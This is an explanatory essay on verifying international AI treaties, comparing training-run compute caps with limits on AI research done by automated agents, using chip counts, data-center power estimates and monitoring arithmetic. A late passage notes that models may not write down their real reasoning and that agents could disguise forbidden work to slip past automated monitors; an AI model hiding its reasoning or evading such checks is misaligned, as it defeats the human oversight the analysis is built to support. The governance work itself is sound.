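# Why limits on software-only AI acceleration are harder to verify than caps on training runs

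## The two kinds of limit and what it means to verify them

Two kinds of rule could slow the development of artificial intelligence (AI). A training-run cap forbids training a model with more than a set number of calculations. A research limit forbids or slows work on better ways of building AI, whether people or AI systems do the work. Rival governments would be unlikely to follow either rule unless they could check that the others were following it too. A cap is easier to check because training a leading model takes whole buildings of specialized chips, which outsiders can find. Research leaves much less to find, and AI systems now do a growing share of it.

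### Training, compute and the sources of progress

AI models learn from examples during training, when a program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, to improve its outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides training into two main stages. In pre-training, developers feed the model enormous amounts of text, images or audio, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. In post-training, they refine the model, for instance by rewarding correct answers to mathematical problems, which generally takes less computation. Inference is the use of the finished model, as when someone asks a chatbot to plan a trip.

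The word "compute" covers two quantities that are easy to confuse. One is the total number of operations in a job, which engineers count in FLOP (floating-point operations, roughly single additions or multiplications). The other is hardware capacity, the number of operations that a set of chips can perform each second. Capacity and time together give the total:

total operations = number of chips × top speed of each chip × share of that speed reached in practice × seconds

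A training-run cap limits the total number of operations in a run. The largest runs have probably passed 10²⁶ operations. Even a small cluster can exceed any cap if it runs long enough, so a cap needs a second rule limiting hardware capacity to make exceeding the cap impractically slow.

Compute, data and algorithms are the three inputs to AI progress. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given level of ability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts its growth at two to six times a year, while the compute used to train the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. These gains multiply, so if compute grows fivefold and efficiency threefold, a developer ends the year with a model that would have taken 15 times the previous year's compute under the old methods. A rule that froze compute would still leave the threefold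 gain from efficiency.

### A draft treaty that contains both limits

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, holds that artificial superintelligence (AI far better than people at every mental task) could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out, article by article, a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress toward superintelligence. The treaty uses three thresholds to define its cap on training runs.

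| Threshold | Total operations | Rule | Time to reach it on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored | 10²² | Runs above it need advance reporting, approved methods and the consent of US and Chinese inspectors | 7.3 days |
| Strict, post-training | 10²³ | No post-training run may exceed it | about 10 weeks |
| Strict | 10²⁴ | No training run may exceed it | 2 years |

The last column follows from the formula. An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, performs about 989 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision and twice as many at 8-bit precision. Sixteen of them running at half their top 8-bit speed perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Under the companion rule on hardware, any connected group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility that inspectors can enter. Anyone may train below 10²² operations without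 asking. Sixteen chips can pass that threshold in about a week, but would have to run continuously for two years to reach the level at which training is banned outright.

The strict threshold is about a hundred times below today's largest training runs, and a little below the 3 × 10²⁴ operations that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. The separate post-training threshold is meant for models that already exist. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations, and had published the weights of many. A treaty cannot recall those weights, but it can forbid anyone to retrain the models heavily.

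The research limit has no numerical threshold. Scher and colleagues would restrict work that significantly raises the abilities of general-purpose AI or sharply cuts the compute needed to build it. They would also restrict methods for training across scattered sites outside monitored facilities, and the development of better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modeling, would remain unrestricted. An international technical body would classify restricted work as "controlled", which could continue under supervision, or "prohibited", and could move the boundary as the field changed.

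The draft relies mostly on people to check compliance. Inspectors could interview researchers, follow where they work and place auditors inside organizations whose permitted work is close to the forbidden kind. The draft also includes one technical check, which is that training runs above the monitored threshold may use only methods on an approved list. An unfamiliar method in the code would be evidence that somebody had done restricted research, but this check works only if the violator uses the new method at a monitored site. Scher and colleagues expect determined intelligence services to notice large research efforts, but they concede that an attempt to develop a different kind of AI might involve only a few researchers and commonly available hardware.

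Even their proposers call research restrictions controversial and normally a bad idea. They propose them mainly because better algorithms weaken a fixed cap on training runs. They assume that algorithmic progress cuts the operations needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. After one year at that rate, a run just within the 10²⁴ cap would match a run of 3 × 10²⁴ operations using the earlier methods, which is the amount used to train DeepSeek-V3. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind most leading models, cut the requirement about sevenfold. An approach other than today's deep learning might need far fewer chips from the start, in which case it could stay under the cap entirely.

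*The Closing Window* (2026) collects estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 3 to 60 times a year. It concludes that regulators would have to keep lowering the cap, and that dangerous training would eventually fit on small clusters that nobody monitors. How long a cap would last depends a good deal on which estimate is right, but even at the lowest, a cap without a research limit becomes less effective every year.

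### Software-only acceleration

That arithmetic is based on a steady pace. The pace could rise, even without new chips, if AI systems took over the research. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes how this could happen. A company builds a model that can do every task in AI research and runs many copies of it on the chips it already owns. The copies find better methods, such as a new architecture, a better training algorithm, cleaner data, or better scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it use tools and plan). The company uses these methods to train a more capable model on the same chips or to run more copies of the old one. The improved workforce then looks for the next set of methods.

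Whether this loop speeds up or fades depends on how much each increase in research effort improves the software. Suppose better software doubles the amount of research work that the chips can support. The next doubling of the software will probably be harder, because researchers pick the easy improvements first. If doubling the research effort still yields more than one further doubling of the software, each round takes less time than the last and progress accelerates; if it yields less than one, progress slows. Forethought compared the past rate of software improvement with the growth in the number of human researchers and concluded that acceleration was plausible. But head-count is a rough measure of research effort, and the comparison leaves out two constraints that the same analysis treats separately: a fixed stock of chips can run only so many experiments at once, and training each new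 generation of models can take months. Forethought thinks that more efficient experiments and shorter training runs could ease both.

In such a loop, a regulator would soon learn little about what the leading developers' models could do from counting chips or training operations. Forethought suggests that governments would have to follow the companies' research progress and test the models they use internally, which is far more intrusive.

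### When verification is good enough

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes verification as checking that all parties follow the rules they have agreed on. Checkers must confirm that declared uses of compute are what the owner says they are, and that there are no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centers. The paper covers only projects that occupy thousands of AI chips for several months. Violating a training-run cap near the frontier would typically take a project of that size, but a smaller project could violate a research limit.

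Before anyone can check a rule, its text has to separate what it permits from what it forbids. *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Woolf, 2011) explains that the 2002 Moscow Treaty limited the United States and Russia to 2,200 deployed strategic warheads each but had no agreed definition of which warheads counted. Each government declared its own number, and neither could confirm the other's. A limit in FLOP largely avoids this problem once the parties agree how to count. A limit on "research that advances general capabilities" would still have it, and the technical body in the MIRI draft would have to rule repeatedly on which research counts.

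No treaty is "100% verifiable", as Woolf puts it. During the 1970s, American officials called a treaty "adequately verifiable" if they were highly confident of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond and offset the danger. The Reagan administration asked for "effective" verification, which also covered lesser violations that might call for a political response, though in practice the two standards were similar. Both allow for some small violations going undetected. With AI, it is hard to tell which violations are small, because a modest experiment may lead to a very important method.

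Short of certainty, verification can still deter. A would-be violator has reason to hold back when

chance of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain from cheating

Cryptographers use a related idea. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell studied parties who will cheat if they can get away with it but do not want to be caught. They thought this described much of business and diplomacy. Their protocols guarantee a minimum probability of detecting each attempt to cheat, called the "deterrence factor". The probability has to apply to each attempt rather than to the whole record because someone who cheats once in 100 times gives the checkers only one chance to notice.

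An example with invented figures shows how the condition separates the two limits. Suppose a government expects to gain 10 units from a forbidden project and to lose 50 if others find out. It breaks even when the chance of detection is 10/50, or 20 percent. If the project is a large training run that checkers would detect 60 percent of the time, the expected loss is 0.6 × 50 = 30, which exceeds the gain, so the government does better by complying. If the project is research on a handful of chips, with a 5 percent chance of detection, the expected loss is only 2.5, so the government does better by cheating. To deter it, the other parties would have to raise the penalty above 200 or make detection more than four times as likely.

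The penalty deters cheating only if the potential violator expects it to be imposed. Woolf recalls that many American analysts opposed arms treaties with the Soviet Union because they expected their own government to do nothing about a violation even if it found one. Superintelligence makes this problem worse, because a state that expected cheating to give it a decisive lead might also expect to be beyond punishment by the time anyone noticed. Early detection therefore matters more than the formula suggests.

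### Who might break a research limit

The chance of detection also depends on who is cheating. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) starts from the MIRI draft and considers three kinds of violator.

A secret state project is the hardest case. It would have skilled security and perhaps its own hidden data centers, and checkers might not know it existed. The state could gain a great deal by breaking the rule, and the usual penalties of domestic law would not apply to it.

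An established AI company has great technical skill, but inspectors know where it is and it generally obeys the law. The parties can agree to put auditors in its offices and review its code. Because the company could lose its business, even a moderate chance of detection may be enough to deter it from cheating.

Lone academics and poorly funded groups may act from conviction, which makes penalties less reliable. Scher expects them to make slow progress, if any, unless they find a new approach to AI. They are also numerous and hard to tell apart from people doing permitted work, though criminal penalties would reduce their number. Scher guesses that a ban would cut total effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. He calls this figure speculative, and it is little help in judging what a state that has decided to cheat would do.

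There are two views on whether research limits are much harder to verify than training-run caps. One is that they are, because a run far above a cap needs thousands of chips in places that inspectors can find, while people or AI systems can work out better methods on hardware too modest to locate, and the resulting knowledge fits in a short document. The other is that software progress must sooner or later require large amounts of compute. Scher cites practitioners who find that many ideas that do well in small experiments disappoint at larger scale, so serious researchers need big tests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) adds that some efficiency gains depend on scale, and that developers need ever more compute to realize them. If that holds generally, a secret discovery is worth little until somebody uses it on a cluster large enough for inspectors to see.

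## Why large training runs are hard to hide

Only a few companies supply the specialized chips needed to train leading AI models. Tens of thousands of these chips use a great deal of electricity and turn nearly all of it into heat. A government that wanted to break a training-run cap would have to obtain, house, power and cool the chips without other governments noticing. The difficulty would depend mostly on where the treaty sets the cap.

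### Counting the chips

Five companies (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) design the chips that provide the large majority of the world's AI computing capacity, according to *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research organization Epoch AI. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's share alone is more than 60 percent, and that the five companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. A chip with twice the top 8-bit speed of Nvidia's H100 counts as two H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also found from records of chip purchases that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Because Google and Amazon both design chips and own large numbers of them, the records of just eight companies would show who holds most of the world's AI chips.

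Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centers. Inspectors would count new chips at the factory and existing ones at the sites where owners report them, then use cameras and repeat visits to check that none had left. This could begin immediately if governments let the inspectors in. Later, inspectors could estimate a chip's location from how long it takes to answer signals from servers in known places, but that would probably require chips that are harder to tamper with. Baker and colleagues would check random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, and think that people with only a few chips could be exempt.

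Smuggling would undermine these records, and the public figures are too rough to reveal it. Epoch AI's estimates for a particular chip are typically uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. An error of 1 percent in the world total would be 200,000 H100-equivalents, enough for several very large training runs at once. A treaty would therefore need factory records of individual chips and a way to trace the millions that companies bought before tracking began. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests inspecting chip factories and comparing customs data with the known needs of declared sites, so that an unexplained surge in imports would stand out.

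China also has its own supply of chips, Huawei's Ascend line. These need high-bandwidth memory, fast memory that sits beside the processor and is scarce in China. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be about 11 percent of Nvidia's. This suggests that smuggling would not let China overtake the United States in total capacity. It could still undermine a cap, because a violator needs only one sufficiently large cluster, and 11 percent of Nvidia's output would fill many.

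### Finding the buildings

The largest data centers now use as much power as a city. San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranked the Anthropic-Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, first, with power for about 1,037 megawatts of computing equipment, followed by Colossus 2 in Tennessee with 946 megawatts and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with 824. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months because newer chips do more with each watt.

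Such sites are easy to recognize from above. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes three features that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. From the type, size and number of the cooling units, analysts can estimate how much heat they remove, and from that how much power the computers use:

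power of computing equipment = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The figure in a permit was almost exactly the same. They expect their estimates of computing power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. They have sometimes made larger mistakes, as at Fairwater, where they misidentified the cooling equipment and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

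Outsiders can estimate the computing capacity of Chinese sites in the same way. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images, company statements and information about chips to estimate that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of computing equipment and the capacity of 81,000 H100 chips, about 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2.

In late 2025, Epoch AI's data center database included 13 large American sites with about 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. By December 3, 2026, it covered about 46 percent. But the owners of these sites mostly had no reason to hide them, and many announced them publicly. Even so, sites under 100 megawatts are harder to find.

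Intelligence services have more sources of evidence than a research group does. Wasil and colleagues point to infrared images, which show waste heat, and to data from electricity grids, though they warn that coarse electricity data may reveal only large violations. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement. The images can help inspectors decide where to look, but a determined state could evade them.

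### How much hardware a run needs

A rough calculation shows how visible a run of a given size would be. Suppose that an H100 reaches 40 percent of its top 16-bit speed in practice, or about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Then one chip performs:

4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day

A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take one H100 chip about 2.9 million days, or 29,000 of them 100 days. Each H100 draws up to 700 watts, and Epoch AI estimates that a data center draws roughly twice as much power as its chips. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, 29,000 chips need about 40 megawatts. The chips alone would cost about $900 million at 2025 prices.

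Newer chips shrink these figures considerably. Nvidia's Rubin chip can perform 17.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 8-bit precision, according to the hardware news site Wccftech. Epoch AI believes most leading training runs now use 8-bit numbers. The table uses the same 40 percent assumption and a guess of 4 kilowatts for each Rubin chip and its supporting equipment.

| Total operations | H100 chips (16-bit) | Power | Rubin chips (8-bit) | Power |
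|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 for 100 days | 40 megawatts | 1,650 for 100 days | 7 megawatts |
| 10²⁴ | 290 for 100 days | 0.4 megawatts | 17 for 100 days | 0.07 megawatts |
| 10²¹ | 8 for under 4 days | 11 kilowatts | 1 for under 2 days | 4 kilowatts |

Part of the difference comes from the switch to 8-bit numbers, which would also halve the number of H100s needed. The rest, a factor of nearly nine, comes from the chip. The H100 estimate is also cautious. Scher and colleagues assume half the top 8-bit speed when they give times for their treaty thresholds, which is 2.5 times the speed used in this estimate.

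A run of 10²⁶ operations is a large industrial project, but it would not need one of the giant sites. It would need about 40 megawatts, which is roughly 4 percent of the power at New Carlisle. Epoch AI has trouble finding sites under 100 megawatts. With Rubin chips, the run would fit in a much smaller building. Satellites would be most useful for detecting a project well above 10²⁶ operations, or a state that built a large site for many purposes.

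A violator with only a few hundred chips would need decades to exceed a cap of 10²⁶ operations. On 290 H100s, the run would take 27 years. Checkers who could account for all but a few hundred H100s would therefore have little to fear from the rest. This leaves aside better algorithms, which would let a violator achieve more with each operation.

Satellites are unlikely to detect a run of 10²⁴, the strict threshold in the draft treaty, because on 290 H100s it would use only about as much power as a few hundred American homes. Scher and colleagues instead rely on the companion rule on hardware, whose limit of 16 H100s is so low that two connected Rubin chips exceed it. Enforcing that rule would require knowing where nearly every new chip was, so a strict cap relies far more on chip records than on satellites. A cap of 10²¹ would be harder still to verify, since anyone with a single server of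 eight H100s could exceed it within a week.

### Training spread over many sites

In ordinary training, chips constantly exchange corrections to the model's weights, so developers put them close together with very fast connections. Distributed training reduces this traffic so that chips in separate places can work on one model. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could together do a large run. Six such sites would be enough for the 10²⁶ run on H100s, and each would draw about 7 megawatts. Developers would have little reason to accept the inconvenience without a treaty, but a state intent on cheating on one might find it worthwhile.

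In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues plan for the worst case, in which distributed training is nearly as efficient as training in one place. They conclude that checkers would have to cover small data centers as well as large ones. That makes the search for buildings much harder, but the run needs no fewer chips, because it still takes the same number of operations, or slightly more if slow connections waste some. Checkers who track chips from the factory can therefore still notice that 29,000 are missing, wherever they end up.

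Baker and colleagues also expect distributed training to weaken inspections of suspicious sites, but think that chip records and whistleblowers could remain effective. Training on thousands of consumer devices is an exception because it would bypass controls on AI chips, but such a project would probably involve many people, any of whom might reveal it.

Inspectors could also limit the connections at declared sites. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside the group and very slow links to the outside. The slow links could carry the text that a chatbot sends and receives, but not the much larger flow of model updates that training requires. Inspectors could check the wiring without seeing the owner's code, but they would have to find the chips first, so this method would not help with hidden sites.

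### Checking what the chips did

A company could also break a cap inside a data center that everyone knows about, for instance by training a model on chips that it says are serving a chatbot. Baker and colleagues break the checks on declared and undeclared uses into four claims:

- The declared work took place as the owner described it.
- The declared work followed the rules.
- Known data centers did no other large-scale work.
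- There are no large clusters that the owner failed to declare.

A sensible violator would target the weakest check, so the chance of detecting a violation is roughly the chance that this check catches it. Perfect records from declared sites are of little use if hidden clusters are easy to build. Knowing where every chip is doesn't help much either if owners can lie about what the chips are being used for.

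Inspectors could check the description of a training run by rerunning randomly chosen parts on computers that both sides trust and seeing whether the results roughly match. They could then count the run's operations and compare the total with the cap. To check for undeclared work, they could add up the chip time that the declared jobs would have taken and see how much was left.

The accounting must also be more exact when the cap is lower. Suppose a site has 100,000 H100s and inspectors review 100 days, or 10 million chip-days. If the cap is 10²⁶ operations, a run that reaches it takes 2.9 million chip-days. Inspectors who account for 80 percent of the time leave only 2 million chip-days unexplained, which is too few for a violation. If the cap is 10²⁴, a run that reaches it takes only 29,000 chip-days, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99.7 percent of the time. Baker and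 colleagues think that measurements from outside the chips are best suited to cases where a small unexplained fraction does not matter. At this site, such measurements would be enough for the higher cap but not for the lower one.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of evidence, each of which could in principle support all four checks. In one layer, security features inside each AI chip would allow it to run only approved system software and have it sign a record of the code and data behind each result. This gives the most direct evidence of what the chip did, but the owner controls the chip that produces it. Researchers with small budgets have broken the security features of leading companies' chips. If such a flaw were in the hardware, the owners might have to replace the chips, and 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

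Two more layers use separate devices, network taps and analog sensors, which engineers could add to existing chips. The taps would record a random sample of the data passing between chips, and inspectors would compare it with what the declared work should produce. The strongest version of the taps would require manufacturers to redesign some of the hardware around the chips. The sensors would measure things such as power use, and a site drawing more power than its declared work required would raise suspicion. Sensors reveal less than taps, and keeping the margin of error small might take one for every chip, or millions in total.

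The other three layers rely on people. Whistleblowers can report a violation, employees can reveal one by accident in interviews, and intelligence services can look for evidence without the other side's permission. Large training projects involve many people who could reveal a violation. OpenAI credited 287 people for GPT-4, Meta 529 for Llama 3, and Google DeepMind 1,254 for Gemini, and these lists probably leave out the people who built and maintained the data centers. A state could confine a secret project to a small, carefully chosen group, and AI systems may reduce the number of engineers it needs, but people would still have to build the site and keep it running.

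Much of the equipment does not yet exist in a form that rival governments could trust. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data center computations are not verifiable today but could be after about five years of serious effort. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* is more optimistic, arguing that inspectors who worked alongside staff, questioned them and examined the hardware could already make it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved training run. The disagreement is partly about inspectors' access. Scher and Thiergart also think that physical inspections can often substitute for missing technology, but governments would have to allow them.

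Military and intelligence agencies are the least likely to accept outside monitoring. Harack and colleagues assume that these agencies will use AI for secret work and that a treaty may need to cover that work anyway. They propose that both sides examine and approve the monitoring hardware, and jointly verify a data center that can analyze secret information without exposing it. Baker and colleagues suggest that such a facility could release little more than a verdict on whether the work complied. An agency might still refuse to let the other side's equipment near its computers.

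Checkers could then use chip records to work out the most computing a closed site could do. If they knew that no more than 500 H100s had gone into a military base, they would know that a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 16 years there. A run of 10²⁴ would take about two months, so they would still have to find out what the chips were doing to enforce the strict cap.

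## Why research by AI systems leaves little for a checker to see

A cluster of 500 H100 chips would need 16 years for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, but it could run perhaps 5,000 AI agents at once, all working on better ways to train models. An agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor, without a person directing each step. A research limit would forbid this work, but an outside observer could not tell it from any other use of a few hundred chips.

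Research limits are likely to be much harder to verify than training-run caps, for four reasons. AI systems can do research on few chips. Checkers have to read the work to know whether the rule forbids it. Reading it exposes secrets that rivals want. A project staffed mostly by AI also has fewer people who might report it.

### How few chips the agents need

AI systems come up with ideas and write code through inference, not training. A simple formula gives the hardware they need:

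chips = number of agents × tokens per second each × operations per token ÷ useful operations per second of each chip

A token is a piece of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word. Suppose that 1,000 agents each write 50 tokens a second, using a model that needs 2 × 10¹¹ operations per token. They need 10¹⁶ operations a second in total. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ at 16-bit precision, but generating text often uses only a small part of that speed because the chip has to keep fetching the model's weights from memory. If each chip runs at 10 percent of its full speed, the 1,000 agents need 100 H100s. These would cost about $3 million and draw about 140 kilowatts, roughly as much as 100 American homes.

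All of these inputs are assumptions, and changing them changes the answer a great deal.

| Agents | Tokens per second each | Operations per token | Share of top speed | H100s | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 2 × 10¹¹ | 10% | 100 | 0.14 megawatts |
| 1,000 | 50 | 2 × 10¹¹ | 40% | 25 | 0.035 megawatts |
| 1,000 | 50 | 10¹² | 10% | 500 | 0.7 megawatts |
| 10,000 | 50 | 2 × 10¹¹ | 10% | 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts |
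| 10,000 | 1,000 | 2 × 10¹¹ | 10% | 20,000 | 28 megawatts |

The last row uses the number and speed of agents from an example of a fully automated laboratory in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026). Such a laboratory would need a data center not much smaller than the 40-megawatt site for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. AI research therefore needs little hardware for projects with thousands of agents at ordinary speeds, but not for the largest projects that AI companies hope to build. Newer chips would reduce the numbers further. Six of Nvidia's Rubin chips, at 10 percent of their top 8-bit speed, could run the 1,000 agents in the first row.

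In a year, those 1,000 agents would use about 3 × 10²³ operations. That is less than a third of the strict threshold in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, and the threshold would not apply anyway because the agents are not training a model. The draft's hardware rule would be a bigger obstacle, because the largest cluster anyone could keep without declaring it, 16 H100s, could run only about 160 agents. Testing the agents' ideas would take more compute, though many useful experiments are small.

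### How much research AI does now

AI agents already do a good deal of the work at leading companies. OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), measured how often agents completed the tasks that researchers gave them. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026), in October agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human help, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Some of the improvement may have come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate. Success also varied by type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that agents failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks related to inference.

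OpenAI researchers' use of AI is growing quickly. OpenAI's earlier report, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), found that the median researcher was using a little over $600 of inference a day at list prices in mid-August. By October the figure was $2,400. This fits the trend in Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. In October, agents worked an average of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day.

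Judging by these prices, 100 chips may be too few for 1,000 agents. At $30,000 each, spread over four years, 100 H100s cost about $2,000 a day. OpenAI's median researcher used slightly more than that per day at list prices, for 5.7 agent workdays, which equals only about two agents running around the clock. List prices also cover profit, electricity and other costs, so the comparison does not show that two agents need 100 chips. But the example ignores that real agents spend much of their time reading long files, and OpenAI's models may need more operations per token. If the true requirement were ten times higher, 1,000 agents would need 1,000 H100s and 1.4 megawatts. Satellites would probably still not detect such a site, but complete chip records would show that the chips were missing.

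People still direct most of the research. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up very little of what agents wrote. It also found that in the six months to July, a person had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that took four to eight hours. In interviews for the November report, OpenAI researchers credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that the company's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights about pretraining for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. The Rundown AI reported that Claude led 26 percent of AI research and development work at Anthropic, its maker, in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Claude "led" a task if it did most of the work from a broad instruction, under human supervision. A secret project that started today would still need capable researchers, though fewer than it would have needed a year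 ago.

Outsiders know all this because the companies chose to publish it. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, warns that research inside companies could speed up enormously with few visible effects until the resulting systems came into use. It finds that evidence about how far companies have automated their research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary disclosures.

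### Telling forbidden research from permitted work

To enforce a cap on training runs, inspectors need to know the total number of operations in each run. To enforce a limit on research, they also need to know what the work is about. Suppose two AI agents use the same model to write code, fix errors and compare test scores. One is building a program that reads X-rays, which the draft treaty would allow. The other is using the same X-rays to test a new training method that would also make language models cheaper to train. The two jobs may use the same number of operations, and only a specialist may be able to tell the code apart.

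Scher suggests that automated tools could help distinguish training from inference by measuring chips' power draw and memory use. That would be enough if the treaty banned all new training, but he expects most realistic definitions of forbidden research to be much harder to enforce this way.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the compute used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models of this class fell by 59.2 percent. Researchers moved to other models, and their work there made up for about 85 percent of the drop, so total chip use hardly changed. A checker who saw only that total would have had little reason to suspect the cut.

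Somebody therefore has to read what the agents write. Lermen assumes that a person reads 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week. The 1,000 agents in the example would produce about 3 billion words a day, enough to occupy some 38,000 full-time readers. In Lermen's own example, 10,000 much faster agents produce about 10,000 times as much text as 1,000 people could read.

Other AI systems would have to do most of the reading and pass suspicious cases to people. Even a very accurate system would raise mostly false alarms, because forbidden work would be rare. Suppose that agents run one million sessions a day and 0.1 percent of them involve forbidden research. The system detects 99 percent of the forbidden sessions and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others:

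- real detections = 1,000 × 0.99 = 990
- false alarms = 999,000 × 0.01 = 9,990
- share of alarms that are real = 990 ÷ (990 + 9,990) ≈ 9 percent

If a reviewer needed ten minutes for each alarm, checking one day's alarms would take about 1,830 hours, or a full working day for nearly 230 people. They would find nothing wrong in ten cases out of eleven, and Lermen warns that false alarms make overseers complacent.

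If a better system wrongly flagged only 0.01 percent of permitted sessions, about 91 percent of alarms would be real. But if a treaty deterred enough violators to make forbidden sessions 100 times rarer, that share would fall back to 9 percent, and the remaining violators would be harder to pick out.

Checkers could also count alarms across whole projects instead of judging single sessions. A project with 100 forbidden sessions would set off about 99 alarms, while an innocent project of the same size would set off about one. If false alarms were independent, an innocent project would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of setting off ten or more. In practice, false alarms would often have the same cause. A medical-imaging team that designs its own training methods might set off alarms every day, and teams like this are the ones inspectors would most need to judge correctly. Counting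 alarms by project would clear most ordinary users, but experts would still have to decide the cases near the boundary.

The text may also be incomplete, because models do not always write down the reasoning that leads to their answers. Lermen points to research on models that reason in internal numbers instead of words. Scher adds that users or agents might disguise forbidden work to get it past the system that reads the text. A cap on training runs largely avoids these difficulties, because runs near 10²⁶ operations are few enough for inspectors to examine each one closely.

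### What reading the work gives away

States need to see enough of a rival's activity to trust that it is complying, but the same access can expose weaknesses that the rival would rather hide. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in the *American Political Science Review* in 2020 that this trade-off between transparency and security is the main reason arms control is rare. An agreement is possible only if

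least access that gives the other side confidence ≤ most access that a state can safely allow

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) applies this argument to AI. One of his examples is the 1963 negotiation over a ban on nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so Washington wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory. Nikita Khrushchev offered three. Each inspection was also an opportunity for spying. The treaty the two governments signed later that year did not ban underground tests, which required intrusive checks.

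Daley also draws on work by Vaynman and Tristan Volpe on why some technologies are easier to control than others. Missile silos are large, stay in one place and have no civilian use, so satellites can count them. A fermenter might produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector may have to enter a factory full of unrelated commercial secrets to find out which. The trade-off between inspection and secrecy is worst when forbidden and permitted work look alike and take place together.

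Daley places large AI data centers between silos and fermenters because they are big and use a great deal of power, but the same chips may serve commercial products and secret military programs. His test case is an agreement under which the United States and China would declare and monitor every training run above a certain number of operations. The records needed to check it could reveal how quickly a country can assemble computing power or how a leading company organizes its work. The inspected government also has to consider what a rival might later learn by analyzing stored records with better AI.

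He proposes designing the monitoring to separate evidence of compliance from everything else and to let the inspected side check what inspectors collected and kept. He calls this "filterability" and considers it unproven against a determined state, even for compute. It is at least conceivable for a training-run cap, because inspectors can learn the total number of operations without learning much about the training method. Under a research limit, however, they have to examine the method itself. An inspector who reads a better training algorithm to decide whether the rule forbids it learns the algorithm, and the inspector's government may learn it too. Scher notes that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to secure.

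An automated reader might get around this by reporting only whether it had found a violation. Scher describes such a system, which would screen an organization's code, experiment records and research documents without showing human inspectors the details. Both governments would have to trust the reader, and inspectors would need proof that it had been given everything. If the owner disputed a verdict, someone would have to look at the work itself.

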